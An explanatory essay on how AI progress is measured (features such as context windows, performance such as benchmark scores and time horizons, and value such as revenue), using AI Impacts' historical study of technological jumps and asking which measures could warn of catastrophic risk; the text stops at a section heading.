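# Feature, performance and value measures of AI progress, and which of them predict catastrophic risk

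## Three kinds of progress measure

Researchers, companies and governments use measures of AI progress to track how AI systems change over time. Some measures describe a system's features, such as how much text it can take in at once or whether it accepts images. Others describe how well it performs, such as the share of test problems it solves. A third kind describes what its work is worth, in revenue or output per worker. People use all three kinds to argue about how fast AI is advancing. Some laws and company safety policies also impose obligations at particular levels of a measure, on the assumption that measures of progress also track danger. That assumption may hold for only some measures.

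The division into features, performance and value comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, though the study behind it was mostly about other technologies. For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020), researchers looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They wanted a baseline for AI, so they studied how often technologies leap far ahead of their own past and in what kinds of trend this happens. To compare kinds of trend, they had to sort the trends by what each one measured.

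### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts defines a feature as a good characteristic that is "not close to encompassing the purpose of most related efforts". Ship size is an example, because shipowners want to carry cargo and passengers at a profit, and a bigger hull only sometimes helps. A performance proxy approximates the purpose itself, as cotton ginned (cleaned of its seeds) per person per day does for ginning. A value proxy, such as the real price of books, approximates the worth of the whole endeavour, all things considered. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes value proxies as roughly measuring net value, which includes costs as well as performance. "Feature measure", "performance measure" and "value measure" are handier names, but the last two kinds are still only approximations.

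The steamship SS Great Eastern shows how widely these measures can diverge. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, yet by Grace's account its owners apparently never filled the holds, and they ran it at a deficit for years before selling it. The enormous advance in ship size brought no advance in the shipping business. Penicillin shows a gap between performance and value. On a tentative reading of the medical literature, Grace found that it cured syphilis little better than the previous drug but was much less terrible to take. That improvement would hardly show up in a cure rate, but it would show up in a measure that included the full burden of treatment on the patient.

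An activity also has no single natural measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight things that a better cotton gin might change, including cotton per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton per worker per day in actual use, that figure adjusted for quality, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, worker injuries, and the number of gins in existence. All eight are reasonable measures, and they need not change together. AI Impacts chose among such measures partly by what data it could find.

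The group also sorted its trends along a second axis, by how much of the world each one covers. Technical measures concern basic physical parameters, such as light intensity or the energy of particles in an accelerator. Product measures concern usable goods and services. Industry measures cover a whole industry, such as total book production, and societal measures cover society at large, such as deaths from syphilis. Each trend is classified on both axes, so ship size is a product feature and light intensity is a technical feature. Thirty of the 38 trends were product features, technical features or measures of product performance. Most of the jumps were in product features.

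AI Impacts sorted trends this way for technologies such as ships, explosives and telegraph cables, and extending the method to AI still needs testing. Only two of the trends concerned AI, chess programs and image recognition, and Grace remarks that "two isn't very many". The study had only three value measures, which she describes as particularly hard to track, and the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth) separately examines whether AI differs from other technologies, and finds the arguments for a difference uncompelling, "but not decisively so". The historical study was about surprising progress, so it offers no evidence on whether feature, performance or value measures give the best warning of harm.

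### Sorting the measures of AI

With that caution, the common AI measures sort as follows. The placements are judgements, and several are arguable.

| AI measure | Kind | Level | What the number omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Feature | Product | Whether the model makes good use of a long text |
| Modalities | Feature | Product | Skill with each kind of input |
| Tool use | Feature | Product | Skill with the tools |
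| Price per token | Value, weakly | Product | How much a token accomplishes |
| Benchmark score | Performance | Product | Whatever the scoring rule misses |
| Time horizon | Performance | Product | Work unlike the test tasks; cost |
| Revenue | Value | Industry | Costs; benefits beyond the price paid |
| Number of users | Value, weakly | Industry | How much each person gets from it |
| Productivity | Performance or value | Product to societal | Depends on where one measures it |
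| Pretraining loss | Performance at prediction | Technical | Everything that later training adds |
| Training compute | Input | None | How efficiently the developer used it |

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It is largely a design decision. OpenAI, describing its gpt-oss models, gives the context length of 131,072 tokens in the same passage as another design detail, the number of attention heads. Modalities are the kinds of material a model handles: text, images and sound. Tool use includes running code and searching the web. Access to a tool is a feature, but what a model gets done with it is performance, and people often talk about access when they mean performance.

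Price per token resembles the real price of books, so it counts as a value measure, but a poor one. A printed book served a reader about as well as a hand-copied one, whereas a token from a new model may accomplish far more than a token from an old one, or the new model may use ten times as many tokens on the same question. The price of completing a fixed task to a fixed standard would be closer to what AI Impacts had in mind.

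A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. A score on it measures performance to the extent that the problems resemble work people want done, and the resemblance can be loose. On SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software, and a repair counts if it passes automated tests. The *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's designers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model with a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Hours are easier to grasp than percentages on a test, but the time horizon still measures performance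 on chosen tasks, as do combined capability indices, which merge many benchmarks into one score.

Revenue is the easiest value measure to find, but strictly speaking it is only a proxy for value, since a company can sell more every quarter and lose money on all of it. User numbers are a weaker proxy, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts the same as a programmer who works with a model all day.

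Productivity is harder to classify. For a single programmer, it is close to a performance measure of the person and model together, but across an economy it is a societal value measure. The two can give different results. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that recent models materially speed up software developers, whereas early 2025 models slowed experienced developers down. Two months later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that aggregate effects were not yet visible in economic statistics.

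### Inputs, loss and the question of purpose

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, fits none of the three kinds because it is an input. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) treats hardware and human research effort as drivers of performance that a model of progress should represent separately. The total compute a company owns is an even less direct input, because training is only one of its uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which calls compute the main input of a frontier lab, points out that serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety all use the same chips.

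Inputs such as training compute only loosely constrain performance. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI developer Magic reported matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about 50 times less compute, or around half of what was used to pretrain GPT-3, a model from 2020. A measure of inputs would put Magic's and DeepSeek's models far apart, though they perform alike.

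Pretraining loss is harder to classify. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so worse predictions give a higher loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress on text prediction is key to understanding the advance of AI as a whole, and the view has some weight because Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If the model's purpose is to predict text, loss is a performance measure at the technical level.

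But hardly anyone uses a chatbot to predict text. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but very different capability scores, 127 and 149. A third, GPT-4.5, had a lower (better) loss than o3 but a worse capability score, 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

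Loss can also get worse while ability stays the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Loss is therefore a good measure of the underlying model but an incomplete measure of the product people use.

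Whether a measure counts as feature, performance or value depends on what the system is for. Context length is a feature of a general assistant, but it is close to a performance measure for a system that a historian builds to read an entire archive in one pass, because the system cannot use a document that does not fit. Brundage argues more generally that the right level of analysis depends on the purpose of the exercise. If the question is whether software can do a customer service worker's job, it is not enough for one system to handle language well and another to handle vision well, since someone would still have to combine them.

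### Dangerous capabilities, and what it takes to predict them

For catastrophic risk, the relevant purpose may be an attacker's. A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute directly to a catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call harm "catastrophic" if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and "existential" if it does not allow recovery. They also stress that useful and dangerous abilities have the same source. For example, a system that writes better code might write code to replicate itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, defines dangerous capabilities with a longer list that includes deception, political strategy, weapons development and self-proliferation.

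Three pathways recur in developers' safety policies: cyberattack, biological weapons and automated AI research. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such policy, and none of the thresholds below is a feature measure. One cyberattack threshold is a tenfold fall in what it costs a malicious expert to discover new "zero-days" (software flaws still unknown to the defenders) or to break critical infrastructure. This is a value measure, like the cost-effectiveness of explosives, except that the attacker gets the value. The biological weapons threshold is whether a non-expert with the model's help could make a viable pandemic agent, which measures the performance of person and model together. The AI research threshold is a dramatic acceleration of progress, or a model that can replace high-level researchers, which is something like a measure of productivity inside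 the laboratory. The harm from automated research comes through later models. Amazon's safety framework, which *Unmitigated?* (2026) quotes, warns that such research could speed up the development of models with more severe weapons and cyber risks.

Ideally, researchers would check progress measures against actual AI catastrophes, but there is no record of any. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where historical data and known failure modes allow precise estimates of risk. Researchers can instead check whether a measure predicts the results of direct tests for dangerous capabilities, including uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without AI help. Even a measure that predicted these results perfectly might not predict catastrophe, which also requires that someone misuse the system or that it go wrong on its own, and that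 safeguards fail.

A measure that predicts risk has to change early enough for someone to act before the danger arrives. Training compute has an advantage here because a developer knows the planned amount before the model exists. Revenue generally comes later, once a product is on sale. Timing also depends on who can see the measure. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton relay a complaint from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that companies typically announce benchmark scores when they release a model, so the best system may be running inside a company long before the public score changes. Cotra wants companies to publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

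The measure must also separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. A general score could be low for a specialised biology model that is hazardous but poor at everyday tasks, and high for a fluent assistant that is of little use to an attacker. On the research pathway, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that benchmarks may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice, or whether it speeds up capabilities more than safety.

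Finally, a useful measure gives few false alarms, which is a stricter requirement than separation when dangerous systems are rare. Suppose that 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and that a measure flags both of them and a tenth of the harmless ones. It separates the two groups well, but about ten of its twelve alarms are false, and a regulator who had to halt a release at every alarm would soon stop trusting it. Such a measure can be good enough to prompt a closer look at a model and still be a bad basis for stopping it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises against treating indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response, and says their value lies in structuring a continuing assessment.

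## How a jump is measured, and what the history of technology shows

A ship five times as heavy as any before it is clearly a jump, but most records are less clear-cut, so researchers have to decide how large an advance must be to count. AI Impacts measured advances in years. For each new record, its researchers calculated how long the old trend would have taken to reach it and subtracted the time that had actually passed, which gave the number of years the record was ahead of trend. Years are easier to compare across fields than percentages, because a doubling is about a year's progress in some fields and several centuries' in others.

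### The calculation

The researchers began with around ninety suggestions, many of them from Facebook, Quora, a bounty on their website and searches of Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Once they had chosen a measure, they settled, for each point in the series, what the past rate of progress had been. The rate was the average between the first and last points of whichever stretch of history seemed relevant, which is cruder than a line of best fit. They treated progress as linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless the data very clearly followed another curve, and in doubtful cases they leaned towards exponential. For a linear trend, the formula is:

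*years ahead of trend = (new record − old record) ÷ progress per year − years since the old record*

AI Impacts illustrates it with invented numbers. The last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units is 100 years of progress at the old rate, and 5 years have gone by, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the amounts:

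*years ahead of trend = ln(new record ÷ old record) ÷ growth rate per year − years since the old record*

If the same trend had been growing by a third of one per cent a year (also 2 units a year at 600 units), the new record would be about 81 years early. The choice of curve makes little difference in this example, but a very large one in some of the real cases.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example, the George Washington Bridge in New York. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 metres to 564, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the old rate, that increase would have taken over 130 years, but it came two years after the previous record, so the jump is roughly 130 years.

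The formula subtracts elapsed time, so if a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in a day, the jump is zero. The researchers kept extrapolating at the old rate after one surprising record and started a new, faster trend only after two in a row. A single spurt could therefore enter the data as two jumps.

A moderate jump is 10 to 100 years ahead of trend, and a large one is at least 100 years ahead. A jump is robust if a researcher judged, without a statistical test, that it clearly broke with a well-established trend. AI Impacts found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both.

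### Where the jumps were

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump. By kind of measure, AI Impacts found this:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Large jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 20 | 88 | 39 |

Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures of product performance averaged 0.3. The five jumps in the "all others" row all come from one trend, the number of books produced in Western Europe, for which the researchers had a data point only every fifty or a hundred years. None of the three value measures jumped, but they were so hard to track that this is weak evidence that value changes smoothly.

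Jumps that were both large and robust made up, on average, only 1.4 per cent of the new data points in a trend but 14 per cent of its total progress. A forecaster who always predicted that no such jump would occur would therefore have been right almost every time, but would have missed that 14 per cent.

### How strong the contrast is

The difference between features and performance is smaller when we count trends that had a jump than when we count the jumps themselves, which total 73 for features and 2 for performance. Of the 24 feature trends, product and technical together, 17 had a jump (71 per cent), compared with 2 of the 6 performance trends (33 per cent). If the kind of measure made no difference and the 19 trends with jumps were distributed at random among the 30, two or fewer would fall in the performance group about one time in nine. Most statisticians would consider that weak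 evidence of a real difference.

Even one in nine is too high, because many of the trends overlap and so aren't independent. The 17 feature trends with jumps cover only nine subjects. Four are about the height of tall structures (25 jumps), four are about ship size (21 jumps), and three are about the speed of crossing the Atlantic (16 jumps). The Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, once for each way of defining the tallest structure. Columbus's second voyage also counts three times, because its ships set records for passengers, messages and military payloads. The 88 jumps came from 63 events.

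The sorting of trends into features and performance is also open to question. The two performance trends with jumps were cotton ginned per person per day and flight airspeed, but the three Atlantic trends, which also measure speed, were counted as features. There seems to be no good reason to treat speed as roughly the purpose of an aeroplane but only a side benefit of a telegraph cable. If the Atlantic trends are counted as performance, 14 of 21 feature trends (67 per cent) and 5 of 9 performance trends (56 per cent) have a jump, and the number of large jumps in performance trends rises from none to eight.

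AI Impacts regards its figures as something like an upper bound on how often technological trends jump in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. In another article, it describes jumps of more than ten years as apparently rare on "natural and desirable metrics". Grace raises the possibility that two types of trend jump equally often but outsiders are better at spotting the jumps in one of them, which would distort comparisons between kinds of measure. This seems quite likely for features, because anyone can see that a tower is twice as tall as its neighbours, but mainly people in the trade notice a sudden fall in the cost of an industrial process.

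The shape of a trend distinguished trends with jumps from those without about as well as the kind of measure did. Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. About half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape had jumps. Some of the jumps may therefore appear only because the researchers fitted the wrong trend line.

One check does favour the original finding. Of the 20 robust jumps, 19 were in feature trends, and the exception was a 1956 airspeed record. Robust jumps occurred in 15 of the 24 feature trends and 1 of the 6 performance trends, a difference that chance would produce about one time in seventeen. But this comparison has the same overlaps, and the difference also mostly disappears if the Atlantic trends are moved to the other group. The history gives some reason to expect jumps in features more than in performance, but much less reason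 to expect performance to be smooth.

### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The Great Eastern, launched in 1858, shows how much can depend on the assumed curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long series for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships, the ships of the line, as a stand-in. The record for all ships can never be below the navy's record, and three years before the Great Eastern the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. The general trend therefore cannot have been much steeper than the naval one.

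Naval tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, had grown by about 0.43 per cent a year since 1637. At 22,990 tons, the Great Eastern had almost six times the capacity of the navy's largest ship of 1855. At that growth rate, the increase would have taken about 419 years. It took three, so the ship was 416 years ahead of the trend. Measured by displacement, which is a ship's weight, it was 407 years ahead.

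But naval tonnage was speeding up in a way that an exponential curve does not capture. A hyperbola fits better. If one plots 1 divided by the cube of tonnage, the points fall along a roughly straight line, and the line reaches zero in about 1869. Zero on that plot means infinite tonnage. On this curve a ship of any size at all was due by 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years early. The Great Eastern scores exactly 11 by tonnage, and 13 by displacement on a similar curve. All the jumps in the navy's own ships, of which there were nineteen on the usual assumptions, drop below ten years and vanish from the count. (AI Impacts' pages disagree slightly about that number, which fits the group's warning that the data contain many small errors.)

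Eleven years is the highest score the hyperbola allows, because the curve reaches infinite size in 1869, so the score does not show that the Great Eastern was nearly on trend. In fact, no one built a longer ship until 1899 or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901. In hindsight the exponential was the better guide to what came next, but in 1857 a careful forecaster with the naval data might well have preferred the hyperbola. Korzekwa recalls that the AI Impacts team disagreed about what they were trying to learn from jumps. The purpose matters here because a historian describing past progress may choose the curve after seeing all the data, but someone who wants a warning has to choose beforehand.

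The designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, may have had little reason to build the ship so large beyond thinking it a good idea. On its first American voyage it took in $120,000, against an expected $700,000. Features may jump partly because a determined enough builder can greatly increase one at the expense of everything else. It is harder to increase performance or value that way, because they already include more of what the builder gave up.

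### Sempere's independent work

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere separately analyses the Great Eastern by length. At 211 metres, it was not quite twice as long as earlier passenger ships, and it held the record for 41 years, which Sempere counts as a jump of about 40 years. This figure measures how long other ships took to catch up, whereas AI Impacts' figure of 416 years is calculated from the trend before the ship. Sempere's measure is useless as a warning because nobody can compute it at the time, but it may be a better indication of how unusual the ship was.

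Sempere also studied the time needed to travel round the world and found four jumps, whose sizes depend heavily on the scale:

| Year | Change | Years ahead, linear | Years ahead, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | First explorers to later followers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Expeditions to liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Ships to aircraft | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Military aircraft to Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft | 1 | 27.5 |

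Gagarin's flight, the first human orbit of the Earth, hardly registers on the linear scale. The logarithmic scale is surely better here, since the linear trend would eventually give negative journey times. It is still uncomfortable that the choice of scale can decide whether the flight was a jump.

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* seeks a fairer estimate of how common jumps are by starting from 50 technologies in a Wikipedia list not compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the jumps looked big, or 24 per cent of the technologies. Sempere guessed that a third of those would prove large and robust under closer study, which lowers the share to 4 in 50, rounded to about 10 per cent. AI Impacts' comparable figure was 32 per cent of trends.

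Sempere's sampling was better, but the method for identifying jumps was looser. It relied mostly on reading each technology's Wikipedia entry and using judgement, with no data series or formula. An AI Impacts researcher replied that, of the eight technologies both projects covered, Sempere had called seven plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had done the calculations and found jumps in three. Sempere may therefore have overcounted, but would answer that AI Impacts' standard of robustness excludes real jumps that lack data, such as the fall in book prices after printing. Both of Sempere's studies support the view that jumps are a regular if uncommon part of technological history. Neither sorts its cases into features, performance and value, so the contrast between these kinds of measure rests on AI Impacts' data alone.

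The writer Gwern objected to the whole exercise in a reply to Sempere, arguing that enough archival digging can make almost any development look continuous on some graph. Such a graph is little help if only a few specialists saw the number rising and they didn't know what it meant. A better question would be whether events moved faster than the people affected could respond. Large ships may have improved gradually in European shipyards and still have come as a shock to Tokugawa Japan. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a smooth trend, though jumps are still worth noticing when they appear.

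### Jumps and lasting changes of pace

The Great Eastern was a one-off, but other jumps came at the start of faster progress. In 1987 researchers found that a ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, when the previous record was about 35. The new record was 140 years ahead of trend, and afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. The 1956 airspeed record was only 19 years ahead of trend, but afterwards the record rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16.

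Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress will follow. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

First, the figure of 14 out of 15 measures how often a trend with a break also had a jump at that point, but someone who has just seen a jump needs to know how often a jump leads to a break. Jumps and breaks coincided at some point in at least 14 of the 20 trends with jumps, but those 20 trends contained 88 jumps in total, many of which did not lead to a break.

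The other problem is that a trend break can create a jump by arithmetic alone. Suppose a field advances by 2 units a year and sets a record every five years. Just after one record, the pace rises to 10 units a year and stays there, so the next record is 50 units higher. At the old rate, that is 25 years of progress. Only 5 years have passed, so the formula gives a jump of 20 years, even though the field advanced steadily at the new pace. In general, if the pace multiplies by *k* and records come *T* years apart, the first record at the new pace is (*k* − 1) × *T* years ahead of trend. Sparse data therefore make trend breaks register as jumps, which probably explains some of the coincidences that Grace counted.

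The same arithmetic can hide a break in the trend when data are plentiful. Land speed records went from gains of 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, but the new records came so close together that none is ten years ahead of a single linear trend fitted to the whole history. AI data are also plentiful. In a field with a new record every three months, progress could speed up tenfold and the first record at the new pace would be only about two years early. A ten-year threshold, set with ships and pyramids in mind, would miss it. AI Impacts' series for the strength of chess programs was smooth enough that Grace noticed a 2008 data point four years ahead of trend.

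### Nuclear weapons

Measured by relative effectiveness, nuclear weapons were the clearest jump of modern times. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the mass of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own mass, so it is in effect a measure of energy per weight. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives rose from roughly 0.5, for early gunpowder, to 1.85. In 1945 Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, reached about 4,500. At the old exponential rate, that improvement would have taken nearly 7,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also considers a linear trend and an exponential trend that excludes early gunpowder, and both give more than 3,000 years. These estimates understate the jump, because Fat Man's figure includes the weight of the whole bomb, while the older figures exclude casings.

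Early nuclear weapons, however, appear to have cost more than conventional explosives for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear weapon cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 per ton if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs that the United States had built by 1946. TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, and the same explosive energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600.

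The cost figures are unreliable. The production cost comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot just before take-off whether he knew what his bomb had cost, and the pilot said about $25 million. The prices for conventional bombs cover only the explosive material, so they understate the cost of a finished bomb. AI Impacts also lacked a long run of earlier prices, so it could not calculate whether cost-effectiveness jumped. The evidence supports only the modest claim that energy per dollar did not clearly improve in 1945.

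Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, finds more support for the explanation that people search hard for improvements on the measures they care about most, and so find many small ones. Armies cared about energy per weight, but they cared more about energy per dollar. Grace rejects, for the bomb, the explanation that people build a thing as soon as it becomes worth its cost, so nothing is a great bargain when it first appears. A few years earlier even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* likewise concludes that nuclear weapons were already worth building by the time they were discovered.

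AI Impacts classes energy per weight as a technical feature and cost-effectiveness as a value measure, but energy per weight was the one that tracked the new threat from nuclear weapons. Weight matters because a bomber can carry only so much, and from 1945 a single bomber could carry enough to destroy a city. An official who followed only the price of explosive energy would have seen nothing remarkable that year.

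The problem may be with this value measure more than with value measures in general. Grace notes that a nuclear attack needs one plane where a conventional attack of the same power needs many, and that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs. A measure of destruction per dollar that included delivery might well have jumped, but no one has compiled it. Energy per weight would not have given advance warning either, because it stayed flat until the weapon existed and then rose more than two-thousandfold.

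Most feature jumps have nothing to do with danger, even among weapons. The Paris Gun of 1918 sent shells some 25 miles into the air, an altitude gain equal to more than two centuries of progress at the earlier rate. But it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and couldn't reliably hit a target smaller than a city. Of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large and robust jumps, three were weapons: this gun, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. The others included a pyramid, a bridge and an unprofitable ship. Someone who raised the alarm at every large jump in a feature would have caught the bomb, but also many ambitious engineering projects that weren't dangerous.

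The cost of nuclear explosive energy eventually fell. AI Impacts very roughly estimates it at $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about 1/26 of the price of TNT, based on an American plan, reported in 2013, for some 3,000 weapons. By then, cities had been vulnerable to nuclear weapons for almost seventy years.

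## AI features: context windows, modalities and tools

The context window is the AI measure most like ship size. Developers state it in their announcements, and the largest advertised window grew almost five-thousandfold in five years. A bigger window helps only if the model can use the extra input.

### From 2,048 tokens to 10 million

| Date | Model (developer) | Advertised window, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
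| June 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 4,096 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8,192, with a 32,768 version |
| May 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million |

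*The Context Length Observation* (Rickard) traces OpenAI's context windows back to 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018. Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase in Claude's window from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, enough to hold *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens). In *22nd November 2023*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted that GPT-4 Turbo had taken the lead in window length from Claude that month, and that Claude 2.1 had now taken it back. *Meta's Llama 4 spans extremes* (Buntz, 2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described Llama 4 Scout's 10-million-token window as "nearly infinite".

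After that, the leading companies stopped competing on context window size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* specification, from September 2026, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, lists the same number for the model OpenAI released in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists 1 million for Google's model, half of what Google offered in 2024. Willison gives 1 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some small firms still advertise large windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a 4-million-token window on 2 December. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) appeared a day later, although "memory" may not mean the context window.

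This makes the context window a poor measure to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, found that among models whose windows were in the ten longest at release, window length grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 10- to 50-fold. Extending that trend from Llama 4 Scout would have predicted windows of roughly 3 billion tokens by December 2026, or nearly 500 million at the bottom of the interval. Meanwhile general ability kept improving. Epoch AI finds that its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024.

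### How early was the 100,000-token window?

Claude's window of May 2023 looks like a jump, and the formula for an exponential trend gives its size. Between June 2020 and March 2023 the record doubled four times, from 2,048 tokens to 32,768, or once every 8.25 months. Getting from 32,768 to 100,000 takes another 1.61 doublings, and Anthropic did it in two months:

*months ahead of trend = 1.61 × 8.25 − 2 ≈ 11*

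So the window arrived about 11 months early. But this depends heavily on where the trend starts and which record stood before it.

| Start of the trend | Previous record | Months per doubling | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 32,768 | 9.5 | 13 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 32,768 | 8.25 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 32,768 | 1.2 | 0 |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 8,192 | 16.5 | 58 |

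The jump disappears completely in the third row, but that row is a bad baseline because it covers less than four months. The last row is harder to dismiss because, by Rickard's account, GPT-4 first supported 8,192 tokens and the longer versions came later. If we count only the standard version, Claude's window was almost five years early, because the old trend is slower and the gap between it and Claude's window is larger.

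With the trend still starting at GPT-3, the later step to Gemini's million tokens came about a year early. Llama 4 Scout's 10 million came less than a month early, because the trend had steepened so much by then that a fivefold increase in ten months was normal. On Epoch AI's 30-fold trend, Llama 4 Scout was about five months late. None of these steps comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which suits slower fields.

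### Why a window can leap, or shrink

A standard language model compares each token with the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A full window of 100,000 tokens requires about 120 times as many comparisons as one of 9,000. Engineers can gradually make longer windows more practical with better algorithms and more memory. But the company chooses the advertised limit, so it can leave the limit unchanged for a year while these improvements accumulate, then raise it tenfold in one announcement.

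Long context windows take a lot of hardware to run. Meta said that Llama 4 Scout required eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for 1.4 million tokens of context, about a seventh of the advertised 10 million, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison found that the companies hosting the model were offering either 128,000 or 328,000 tokens, so most customers could not use the full window on the day Meta announced it.

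Prices show the same constraint. TrustList reports that GPT-6.2 Astra normally costs $8 per million input tokens, but that a request with more than 272,000 input tokens is charged double for all of its input. A request that fills the maximum input of 922,000 tokens therefore costs about $14.75 for input alone. Companies with nearly identical windows can differ considerably in how often they want customers to fill them. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5 at any length, so the same request costs $9.22.

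The definition of a context window varies between models. GPT-6 Astra's 1,050,000 tokens consist of 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. 杨 (2026) explains in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a Chinese news report, that Gemini 4 Argon's input, reasoning and answer all share one window. Its answer can in principle run to a million tokens, but only if the input and reasoning take up almost none of the window.

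A newer and better model may have a smaller context window, so judging progress by window size alone can make a developer appear to have gone backwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a window of 1 million tokens. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December, had a window of 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

### How much of the window a model can use

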